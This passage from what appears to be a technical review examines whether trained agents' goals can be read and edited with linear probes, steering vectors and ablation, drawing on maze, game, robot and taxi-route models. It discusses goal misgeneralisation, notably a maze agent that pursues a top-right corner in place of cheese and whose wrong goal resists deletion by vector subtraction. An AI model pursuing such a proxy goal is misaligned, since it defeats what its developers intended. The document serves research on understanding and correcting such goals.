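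They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also compared v with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

| Comparison with v | Range of average effect sizes across traits and models |
|---|---|
| v plus a random unit vector (10 tried) | 0.06 to 0.19 |
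| v plus a random unit vector (50 tried) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| First principal component in place of v | 0.005 to 0.25 |

In the test with 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages exceeded the threshold (sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama). An earlier version of the paper, which scored traits with simple word-based rules, compared the vectors on four kinds of prompt. All 24 of its effect sizes were above 0.2, with an average of 0.35. Even so, most of the differences are small, which could be because the vectors are interchangeable or because the tests were too easy to pass.

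### Were the tests hard enough?

The random vectors may have been too short to matter. They had length 1, whereas v was an average of raw activation differences. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report v's length. If it was 10, adding a unit vector at right angles would turn v by less than 6 degrees, and we would expect little to change. If it was 1, the same addition would turn v by 45 degrees, which would be a much harder test.

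The original vectors may also have steered only weakly. If v raised a trait by only 0.1 standard deviations, then by this measure leaving the model alone would count as equivalent to steering with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the steering strength from 0 to 3 and found that the curves for v and the altered vector nearly overlapped. The curves would also overlap if both were flat because neither vector had much effect, so the important comparison is between v and no steering.

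One of their most striking results adds to this doubt. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine of the angle between v and the principal component was −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the effect size between them was only 0.19. Scale both vectors to length 1 and write the principal component as −0.54v + w, where w is at right angles to v. If the two vectors have the same effect under the linear approximation, then

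−0.54Jv + Jw = Jv, so Jw = 1.54Jv

The part at right angles would have to push the output in the same direction as v and 1.5 times as hard. This is possible, but then w is certainly not in the null space. A simpler explanation may be that neither vector changed sentiment much.

Direct evidence also indicates that the random vectors were not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations, which shows the directions in which activations vary. The Jacobian shows which directions affect the output, and later layers could respond strongly to a direction in which the activations rarely vary. Even by their estimate, the null space covers only 86 to 94 percent of the dimensions, which would leave roughly a quarter to a third of a random vector's length outside it.

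In direct measurements of the logits, a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length shifted them 54 to 105 percent as much as v did. A vector in the null space would not have shifted them at all. In the earlier version of the paper, adding such a perpendicular vector left the most likely next token unchanged in 81 to 96 percent of cases, but agreement would also be high if v itself seldom changed that token.

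A random vector can leave a trait unchanged without being in the null space. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any direction chosen in advance. So it may shift many logits slightly but barely change the few combinations of logits that make a text sound more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a similar explanation, comparing the effect of v to a steady wind and that of the random vector to turbulence.

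The general conclusion is still plausible in a narrower form. Many vectors could produce the same formality score, because a single number cannot determine a vector with thousands of entries. Showing that those vectors also produce the same output is much harder. A better test would be to calculate J for many prompts, find directions that have almost no effect on the output for any of them, and add vectors in those directions that are at least as long as v.

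### The same steering, a different ablation

Two vectors that steer a network identically can have different effects when ablated. Suppose a network's output is the first of two activations, and h = (2, 4), so the output is 2. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ by (0, 1), which is in the null space because it has no effect on the output. Adding (1, 0) to h gives (3, 4), and adding (1, 1) gives (3, 5), so the output is 3 in both cases.

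Ablating (1, 0) changes h to (0, 4), so the output is 0. To ablate (1, 1), you calculate how much of it h contains, (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, and subtract 3 × (1, 1). This leaves (−1, 1), so the output is −1. For a general h = (h₁, h₂), the output after ablating (1, 1) is (h₁ − h₂) / 2, which depends on h₂ even though h₂ had no effect on the output before the edit.

The results differ because ablation also uses the vector to measure how much to subtract. Under the linear approximation, ablating v changes the output by

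−[(h·v) / (v·v)] Jv

Adding v₀ to v leaves Jv unchanged but generally changes the fraction in front of it. Suppose steering with either of two different vectors has the same nonzero effect on the output. If the activations vary in every direction, ablating one vector cannot have the same effect as ablating the other on every input. We can therefore use ablation to distinguish vectors that have the same steering effect. However, ablation is often a large change, and the linear approximation is less reliable for large changes.

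The coin and the wall show how the two ambiguities can combine. The training data gave the direction (1, 1), but the policy was using (0, 1). These differ by (1, 0), which has no effect on a policy that reads only r. The table shows the wall signal r after three tests of each vector:

| Test | r when using (0, 1) | r when using (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add twice the vector to the distinguishing input (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
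| Ablate on the training input (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate on the distinguishing input (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

Even on the distinguishing input, steering with the wrong vector sends the agent towards the coin, because steering makes r positive and the coin is on the right. Only ablation on a distinguishing input reveals the mistake.

### How precise does the direction have to be?

The mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants to make the agent run to the right, since either vector does that. Joshi and colleagues say that a successful steering vector can control behaviour without corresponding to a variable in the model's own computation. To show that it does correspond to one, they would look for evidence that the vector also works on other kinds of input and affects little else. Interpretability papers may often overstate their findings. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi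 and colleagues judged that about half could be taken to mean more than the evidence supported.

Joshi and colleagues propose that the task should determine how precisely a representation must be identified. They say that sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the representation only up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a constant shift), because such a map preserves what a linear probe can read. Steering may need only the subspace for a concept or a group of related concepts, without separate axes inside it. Editing what a model knows requires identifying each element of the representation separately, though not its scale or its position among the others. They present this as a starting point for research and ask which weaker forms of identification are enough in practice.

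Their list does not include ablation. In the coin example, which directions the engineer needs to identify depends on what they want to keep. To stop the agent from following either signal, they can remove the whole plane that contains c and r, without identifying the two directions separately. To remove the wall's influence but keep the coin's position, so that further training could teach the agent to use it, they need the separate direction for r. Even then, the policy would still ignore c until that training took place.

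## Can the goals of trained agents be read linearly?

Researchers have looked for goal directions in agents that play video games, control robot arms and navigate Manhattan. They can often use a linear probe to identify what an agent is heading for. Edits along the probe's direction change the agent's behaviour less often, and some networks store information about the target in a form that no single direction captures.

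### One scale for several targets

Heist belongs to the same collection of video games as CoinRun. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and uses them to open the matching locks before reaching a gem. Researchers trained a small convolutional network that plays the game almost perfectly. They trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object was the current target and which way the agent should move.

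| Probe accuracy (%) for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction of movement | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The convolutional (conv) layers come first, followed by the fully connected (fc) layers, in which each output depends on every input. The probes predicted the target almost perfectly from the middle layers, and they predicted the direction of movement best just before the end of the network.

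The scores near 20 percent are no better than chance, but they don't show that the information is absent. Individual channels in conv1a detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90 percent accuracy. The layers near the output must also carry the direction of movement in some form, because the agent goes the right way.

In the Heist agent, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. The researchers tested this by putting each object in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and replaying the same moves. The levels rose and fell together during a run, with an average correlation of 0.96 in conv3a and 0.93 in conv4a. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, and these did not find a separate feature for each object either. In a simpler maze game, other researchers did find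 channels that tracked a piece of cheese.

With a code of this kind, ablating a direction can change the agent's target instead of removing it. Suppose that h·u, the component of the activations h along a unit direction u, is −12 when the blue key is next, −8 for the green key, −4 for the red key and 0 for the gem. A probe that measures h·u can distinguish all four targets, with thresholds at −10, −6 and −2. Adding 4u changes "blue" to "green". Ablating u sets h·u to 0 on every level, which sends the agent to the gem even if the experimenter didn't intend that.

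The real agent behaved partly like this. The researchers added the same number to every activation in a layer, which steers the agent along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction not fitted to any target. They tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without an edit, the agent went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 throughout conv4a sent it to the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 percent of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze. Steering vectors made for particular objects gave much less control.

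A single scale does not explain all the results, though. If red comes after green, subtracting should not lead to the red key, but it did, and the researchers could only suggest that the signal wraps around. The gem was also hard to select. The best offset in conv4a sent the agent to the gem 3 percent of the time, and the best in conv1a did so 50 percent of the time.

In conv4a, activations were strongly negative along the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and they rose to nearly zero once it had collected the object there. Over one episode, the average activation in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the other arms contained. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough. These activations therefore seem to mark places to visit rather than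 kinds of object, which would explain why the level of activity depends on the target. This experiment is better evidence than the offsets of how the agent normally chooses, because these activations are often zero anyway.

The fixed order of the keys also makes the probe results harder to interpret, because the current target always corresponds to a particular stage of the level. A probe with 99.3 percent accuracy could be detecting either "the green key is next" or "one key collected, two to go". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites a similar result from El-Gaby and colleagues, who found a neural code in mice for progress through a task. Separating the two in Heist would require inputs on which they differ, such as levels with a different key order, and an agent that had learned to play those levels.

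### Could the probe have read the screen instead?

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources, fighting monsters and making tools. Researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play it and listed goals it might be pursuing at any moment. Linear probes on the activations predicted these goals with high accuracy. However, probes trained on the raw observation, the description of the game that the network receives as input, did about as well.

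To see why this baseline matters, imagine an agent that has a pickaxe and is standing next to some coal. Anyone who looks at the game can guess that it will mine the coal, and so can a linear probe on the observation. If the network's activations preserve most of its input, a probe on the activations will succeed as well, even if the network never computes anything like a goal. The useful quantity is the difference:

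gain = accuracy from activations − accuracy from the observation

A network can't create information about its situation that its inputs lack. What it can do is put the information into a form that a linear probe can read. A positive gain therefore suggests that the network has done some of the work of figuring out the goal. (In an agent with a memory, it could also mean that the activations contain something from earlier observations, so a strict baseline would include those too.)

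A gain of zero doesn't show that the network has no goal representation, because it might use a fact that was already easy to read from the input, such as the amount of coal it has. The researchers also tried the probes' directions as steering vectors, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals, and they had more success when they changed its weights. They concluded that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly in its activations and probably relies on reflexes triggered by particular situations. But the failed steering does not rule out a non-linear representation.

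The Heist probes need the same comparison. The closest they have is the 20 percent score in conv1a, which suggests that the later layers made the target easier to read. But conv1a is not a very strict baseline, because some of its single channels already detected some of the objects.

Sokoban is a harder test. In this puzzle game, the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) both study recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. Linear probes can read the agent's plan from this hidden state, and editing the plan changes what the agent does.

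*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* applies probes at each square of the network's hidden state, which has the same grid layout as the level. One set of probes predicts which way the agent will move and another predicts which way the boxes will move. Together, their predictions form a map of intended moves. Other probes predict the next box and the next target. The data leave out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming, so a probe direction that works in the middle of an episode may not work at its start.

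*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested its probes on hard levels that a greedy strategy can't solve, which serves a similar purpose to the Craftax baseline. On an easy level, the best plan may be to push each box towards the nearest marked square, which a probe could largely work out from the layout. On the hard levels, the right push can depend on what will be in the way several moves later, so a probe is less likely to get it from a weighted sum of features of the current screen.

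In Sokoban, the probes read a plan for reaching an objective that never changes, since every level requires all the boxes to be on marked squares. Editing the plan can change the agent's route, but it does not change the agent's objective.

### A test that no linear probe could pass

A language model acting as an agent usually gets its goal from the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The prompt contained a text map of the whole grid. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, to predict whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

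A non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units was right about 70 percent of the time. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* interprets this gap as a sign that the model encodes its environment non-linearly.

The design of the probes offers another explanation. Each probe received the activations h together with the column x and row y of the square in question. A linear classifier with these inputs gives each label c a score

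s_c = w_c·h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c

where w_c, a_c, b_c and k_c come from training. Take a goal square with open floor to its left and right. To label all three squares correctly, the probe needs the difference between the "goal" score and the "open" score to be positive in the middle and negative on both sides. Moving one square to the right always changes this difference by the same amount, a_goal − a_open. If the difference is positive in the middle and grows to the right, it is still positive on the square to the right. If it shrinks to the right, it is positive on the square to the left. The probe must therefore get at least one of the three squares wrong.

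A linear probe would do worse than a non-linear one even if the model stored the goal's column perfectly along a single direction u. Deciding whether square x contains the goal requires checking whether x is close to h·u, for example by calculating (x − h·u)², which only the non-linear probe can do. We therefore can't infer from the gap between 39 and 70 percent whether the goal's position has a direction. A fairer test would fit linear regressions that predict the goal's column and row from h alone.

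The non-linear probe found 83 to 99 percent of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but often labelled their neighbours as goals too. Even on 15 × 15 grids, its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position. On average, 58 percent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the map the probe decoded, so the agent may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

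The probes don't show whether the model uses the information at the place where they found it. Patching a single layer there did not change the model's moves. The model can attend to the text map at any point, so the probes may have decoded a summary that isn't necessary for choosing moves.

Keys also attracted the agent, even when they were of no use for reaching the goal in the prompt. In grids with a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The map probe had no label for keys, so even a perfect map of the goal square would not have shown this attraction.

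### One direction in one robot, several in another

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models have a vision-language part that processes the inputs and a separate part, called the action expert, that generates the movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested whether editing a model's activations could make the robot do a particular task when the instruction did not specify one.

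They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, in a scene where several tasks were possible. They had already recorded the activations under both the true instruction and the filler, so they could calculate a difference of means at each position in the text. One edit added a separate vector at each position. Another averaged these vectors and added the same direction everywhere. A third replaced the activations with their means under the true instruction. The table gives the number of simulated episodes in which π0.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, and SmolVLA, which has 450 million, completed the chosen task:

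| Instruction and edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 |
| Filler, activations replaced | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 |
| Filler, separate vector at each position | not reported | 26 of 50 |
| Filler, one direction everywhere | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Filler, random direction | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Filler, edit for another task | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 |

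For π0.5, one direction was enough for nine of the ten tasks. The random direction had the same length, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the network. For SmolVLA, one direction failed at every strength Grant and colleagues tried. Its activations did contain the information, because replacing them worked almost as well as giving the true instruction.

Linear methods can work on SmolVLA's goal, since adding a separate vector at each position worked about half the time. The useful direction seems to depend on the position, so averaging across positions destroys it. For example, if the vector is (1, 0) at one position and (−1, 0) at the next, the average is zero. Some of the contrast between the two models may also come from their tasks. The tests on π0.5 used ten tasks with various goals in a shared scene, while the tests on SmolVLA used five tasks that involved picking up different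 objects.

Grant and colleagues point out that their edits came from runs in the same scene under the true instruction. The edits therefore restore goals that the model can already carry out. The experiment also applied them only when there was no instruction, so it doesn't test whether they could override a competing goal. A direction that supplies a missing goal might not be strong enough to replace an unwanted one. The experiment used addition and not ablation, so it also doesn't show that removing the direction would stop the robot from doing its task.

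In the late layers of all five vision-language-action models in the study, linear probes could tell with over 99 percent accuracy what kind of prompt the model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, but the models often ignored this information when the scene suggested an obvious task. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. The layers where edits worked also differed from the layers that were best for reading. In π0.5's vision-language part, they first tried layers 9 and 13 and found no edits that worked, then succeeded at layers 2 and 5.

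Grant and colleagues found a similar result in the action expert. In one layer, 20 of the 1,024 dimensions separated four tasks with 72 percent accuracy. When they copied the values of these 20 dimensions from one task into another, the robot still completed its original task every time in three of five pairs of tasks. Copying all 1,024 dimensions made it fail completely in four of the five pairs. The 20 dimensions therefore helped identify the task but did not determine which one the robot performed.

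The expert seems to represent places rather than objects. In a test on a physical robot arm, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, then replayed activations from an earlier run. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the replay, it went to the object. A researcher who had labelled the replayed activations "the goal of picking up the object" would have mispredicted what the arm did.

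### Stopping at the destination

A transformer trained on taxi routes has some of the clearest goal directions found so far. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a network that had learned to continue random walks through Manhattan. The network takes an origin, a destination and the previous moves as input, and predicts the next move or a token that ends the ride.

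To find out what makes the model stop, Beckmann and colleagues gave each taxi ride two alternative destinations: the intersection the taxi had reached, and one at least 15 moves away. The rest of the input was identical, so the difference of means, which they used as the at-goal direction, could not reflect the route or the current position. They fitted the direction and a threshold on half of 1,500 pairs, and the readout at layer 20 was correct for every pair in the other half.

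That accuracy shows that the model compares the destination with its own position. A probe on only one of the two could not establish this. The accuracy alone does not distinguish being at the destination from being near it, because none of the alternatives was close by.

Adding the direction made the model stop in the wrong place. In 400 states where the destination was far away, the end token became the most likely prediction 98.3 percent of the time when the added vector was as long as h, and every time when it was twice as long. These are large edits, but their size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because adding a random vector of the same length never had this effect.

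However, the model can stop for other reasons. Among long rides, Beckmann and colleagues found the at-goal direction active at the last step in 93 percent of those that stopped at the destination, but in only 13 percent of those that stopped elsewhere or ran out of moves. In this second group, the model still gave the end token an average probability of 0.89. They also found a separate "give-up" feature that promotes stopping when the destination is still far away late in a ride. Ablating the at-goal direction might therefore not keep the model from ending a ride.

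Representing the compass bearing of the destination takes two dimensions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted rides into 16 groups by this bearing and fit a plane to the groups' mean activations. Each bearing corresponds to an angle in the plane, much as the days of the week can lie on a circle. On new rides, the decoded bearing was typically off by 18 degrees. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi headed the chosen way with the same typical error.

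They then removed the whole plane. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 percent, while removing a random plane left it at 94 percent. Over 99 percent of the moves were still legal, so the edit did not simply break the model. For destinations only 3 to 6 moves away, 68 percent of rides still arrived. Random wandering sometimes reaches destinations that close, so the model did not necessarily have another source for the bearing.

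Another direction affects how direct the taxi's route is. The model was trained on random walks, so it normally takes a roundabout route, and its successful rides averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest path. Beckmann and colleagues found the direction by comparing rides that ended at the destination with rides that passed through it and continued. Subtracting the direction reduced the average to 1.3 times the shortest path, and 89 percent of rides still ended at the destination, compared with 95 percent before. Adding it at about half that strength lengthened the routes and reduced the share that ended at the destination to 42 percent. The direction therefore affects how strongly the model pursues a destination, but does not specify which one.

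### Many networks, one goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object to all such probes on the grounds of multiple realisability. Two systems can implement the pursuit of the same goal in completely different ways, and even a single system may have several algorithms for it. There may therefore be no internal pattern that means "seeking cheese", in which case a probe trained to find one has nothing stable to learn.

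Their evidence is the experiment in which classifiers could not tell from the weights of up to 1,000 small networks which of two tasks each one had learned, even though the tasks were easy to tell apart. Giving the classifiers more examples did not help.

A linear classifier that predicts networks' tasks from their weights tests for a code that all the networks share. A network can have a readable internal code that the others don't share. Consider a network with two weights that outputs w₂w₁x. Task A is to output a number with the same sign as x, and task B is to output one with the opposite sign. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve task A, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both solve task B. A linear classifier gives each pair of weights a score pw₁ + qw₂ + k. The scores of the two A networks add up to 2k, and so do the scores of the two B networks, so the classifier can't score both A networks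 above zero and both B networks below.

Inside any one of these networks, though, a probe on the middle activation w₁x can read the sign of x without error. The probe's direction depends on the network, so a probe from a network with w₁ = 1 is always wrong in one with w₁ = −1. A probe therefore needs to be fitted to the network it is used on, as the researchers did with the agents above. In this example, a non-linear classifier could solve the original problem by multiplying the two weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's non-linear classifiers also failed, but they acknowledge that their choice of classifiers could be the reason.

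The objection holds for comparisons between agents. π0.5 and SmolVLA can both carry out instructions, yet a single direction restores the goal in π0.5 but not in SmolVLA. But some formats do recur. Beckmann and colleagues compared five transformers with different sizes, training data or training objectives, and found a compass plane that could steer each one, with typical errors of 17 to 26 degrees, though they had to fit the plane separately for each model.

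The reply also doesn't show that a network's objective can be read in the same way as its targets. The probes on the agents above mostly read targets, which change from one input to the next within the same network. Their success shows that a network's targets can be readable even when different networks encode them differently. In the experiment, however, each network had one fixed task, which resembles an objective.

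### Which goals are readable?

In the agents where a linear readout and an edit agree best, the goal changes from input to input. The taxi gets a new destination for each ride, the robot gets a new instruction for each task, and the Sokoban agent must choose which box to push next. Training rewards these networks for keeping track of the current target, and the changes give researchers the contrasting examples they need to fit a direction. The Craftax agent also has to do different things at different times, but the right choice is often obvious from the observation, so it may have gained little from representing its goal separately. These are only a few agents, and researchers are more likely to publish a direction that works, so the pattern may not hold in general.

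Nearly all the goals that can be read linearly are targets. The Heist activations mark places to visit, the GPT-OSS-20B probes locate the goal square, and the robots' directions specify which of several familiar tasks to do. The Sokoban plans describe how to reach a fixed objective. The taxi's compass gives the bearing of its destination, and its at-goal direction indicates when it has arrived.

The direction that controls how directly the taxi travels comes closest to an objective. It may be readable for the same reason as the targets, because the training data included both rides that ended at the destination and rides that went past it. The CoinRun agent's training had no such variety, because moving right worked in every level. None of these experiments found a direction for an objective that stayed the same throughout training.

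## Can a maze agent's wrong goal be edited away?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and an experiment on one of these agents is the closest thing to a direct test of deleting a wrong goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) computed a vector that draws the agent towards the place it wrongly prefers. Subtracting this vector from the activations did not make the agent less likely to go there.

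### Cheese or corner?

The agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze. Its network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was on a random free square in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes ignores it and continues towards the top right.

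"Go to the corner" fitted the maze agent's training data less well than "move right" fitted CoinRun's. An agent that went to the corner square and stopped would often have missed the cheese, so the maze agent also had to learn to look for cheese within the region. Langosco and colleagues trained another network with the cheese always on the corner square. Turner, who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, reports in a separate post that this second agent never detours for cheese.

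In the 5 × 5 case, the cheese's position changed from maze to maze while the region stayed fixed. The readable goals in the other agents also changed from input to input, which suggests that the cheese should be easy to find in this network and the corner should be hard to find.

Mini and colleagues first tested whether they could predict where the mouse would go. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those that had the cheese outside its training region and a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time.

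The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse can get its reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that features of the maze influence which one it follows. The regression eliminates only a little over a third of the baseline's errors, so it leaves a lot unexplained. Describing the mouse as heading for the corner is also a simplification, because in some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner and sometimes settles at a dead end well below the corner.

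### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels' activations with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it.

To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked the most probable move at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese. The 40 percent is hard to judge because a new cheese location doesn't always call for a new move. Moving the real cheese and counting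 the changed moves would give a maximum to compare it with.

A comparison with 11 randomly chosen channels gave weaker support. The table shows how much patching changed the action probabilities, averaged over the free squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

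Only the cheese-tracking channels were more disruptive when the cheese location changed. But they also had the larger effect when the location stayed the same, so they must carry more than the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves.

Editing these channels can give the mouse a new destination. When the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this for every square with a normalised path probability. If p₁ to p_t are the probabilities of the t moves on the shortest path to a square, then

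P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and editing one activation in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. These figures are averages per step, not probabilities of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. In both cases, it could still arrive after a detour.

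Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. The edits also became less reliable as the target got farther from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the mouse's usual preference still influenced where it went.

As in the Heist agent, the edited activations seem to mark a place to go. An earlier post by the same team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why it wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for any part of the network that draws the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. Channel 55 fits that definition, but editing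 it changes where the mouse goes without changing how the mouse responds to cheese in general, so the channel represents a target rather than an objective.

### Two vectors and four edits

Mini and colleagues also tried to make each goal stronger or weaker. They computed two steering vectors at the same layer, each from a pair of mazes:

v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

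v_corner = h(maze with a path to the extreme top right) − h(same maze without that path)

They computed both vectors with the mouse on its starting square, then added or subtracted them wherever the mouse went. On the starting square, subtracting v_cheese simply restores the activations for the maze without cheese. On other squares the cancellation is no longer exact, so it was not obvious that the edit would work there. The table shows what happened at the decision squares of 100 mazes:

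| Edit | Effect on the mouse | Effect needed to correct the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese | The opposite |
| Add the cheese vector | No change | More likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner | The opposite |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No change | Less likely to head for the corner |

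The two edits that would correct the misgeneralisation have no effect, while the other two make it worse. Mini and colleagues tried other multiples of both vectors and found no appreciable difference, so the strength of the edit doesn't seem to be the problem.

Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as taking the cheese out of the maze. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the vector doesn't work just by disrupting the network. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, so each location needs its own vector and none is a general direction for cheese. The edit hides the cheese, but it doesn't show whether the mouse still has a tendency to seek it, because with no cheese in view the mouse would head for the top right either way.

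The top-right vector is more general. Turner took the vector from one maze and used it to draw the mouse to the top-right corner of another with different walls. In one maze, the mouse still behaved sensibly with the vector multiplied by 10, but its moves stopped making sense at 20. The effects of the two vectors also roughly add up, so the researchers could make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner by applying both.

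The failed subtraction matters most for deleting goals, because the top-right vector is the only one of the two that concerns the proxy goal. Subtracting it had "basically zero impact" in the two mazes that Turner shows, and he writes that he doesn't know why. The vector still passes the usual test of steering, since adding it produces more of the unwanted behaviour without making the mouse incompetent. A researcher who had tested only addition might have concluded that this was the direction of the wrong goal and that deleting it would leave a mouse that seeks cheese.

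Subtracting a fixed vector is steering rather than ablation, and neither Mini and colleagues nor Turner reports trying ablation. If the activations in an ordinary maze contain little of the direction, ablating it would also change little.

### Why did the corner keep its pull?

The vector may miss most of what draws the mouse to the corner. The two mazes used to compute it differ only in whether a path leads to the extreme top right. Subtracting one maze's activations from the other's cancels out anything that draws the mouse towards the top right equally in both.

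A simple formula shows how such a vector could work in one direction only. Suppose that the pull of the corner is

pull = b + max(0, z)

where b is a constant and z depends on the path, with z = 1 if there is a path to the extreme top right and z = −1 if there isn't. The vector then stands for a change of 2 in z. Adding it in a maze without the path raises z from −1 to 1, which raises the pull from b to b + 1. Subtracting it in the same maze lowers z from −1 to −3, and the pull stays at b.

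The network does contain functions like this. The block after the edited layer begins by setting negative values to zero, although another connection carries those values around that step. The cheese vector could fail in the opposite way for a similar reason. Subtracting it can hide cheese that is there, but adding it may make no difference if the network already registers the cheese fully. In a network trained with the cheese in the top-right 6 × 6 region, however, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in at least one maze.

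On this account, the top-right vector represents a fact about the maze rather than the agent's preference for the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. That fits the finding that adding the vector works, but subtracting it should then lower the priority, and it doesn't.

The constant b could also be a default with no representation of its own in the activations. In training, going up and to the right was almost always a good way to start, wherever the cheese was. The later layers could have learned to favour those moves unless something else overrides them. An engineer would then have no vector to subtract in the middle of the network.

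*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) gives some support to this explanation. It describes the same network in a 15 × 15 maze with no walls or cheese. The mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only near the edges and other corners, and in the middle its moves had no consistent direction. If the corner were a target like the cheese, we would expect the mouse to head for it from anywhere in the maze. But the mouse never saw an empty maze in training, so its behaviour there may not show much about ordinary mazes.

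The same experiments give another example of a network holding information it doesn't always use. The cheese affected the mouse's moves only when the two were fairly close. Yet linear probes trained on every combination of mouse and cheese positions detected the cheese perfectly in most layers, and with 90 percent accuracy at the output that chooses the moves.

A third explanation is that several circuits pull the mouse towards the corner, so weakening one leaves the others in place. This comes from shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts. Turner and his colleagues had this theory in mind when they chose their experiments. They have some evidence of separate circuits for the cheese. Editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channels 55 and 88 affects it across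 more of the maze. The effect of distance on the mouse's choices also fits the idea that different circuits have the most influence in different mazes.

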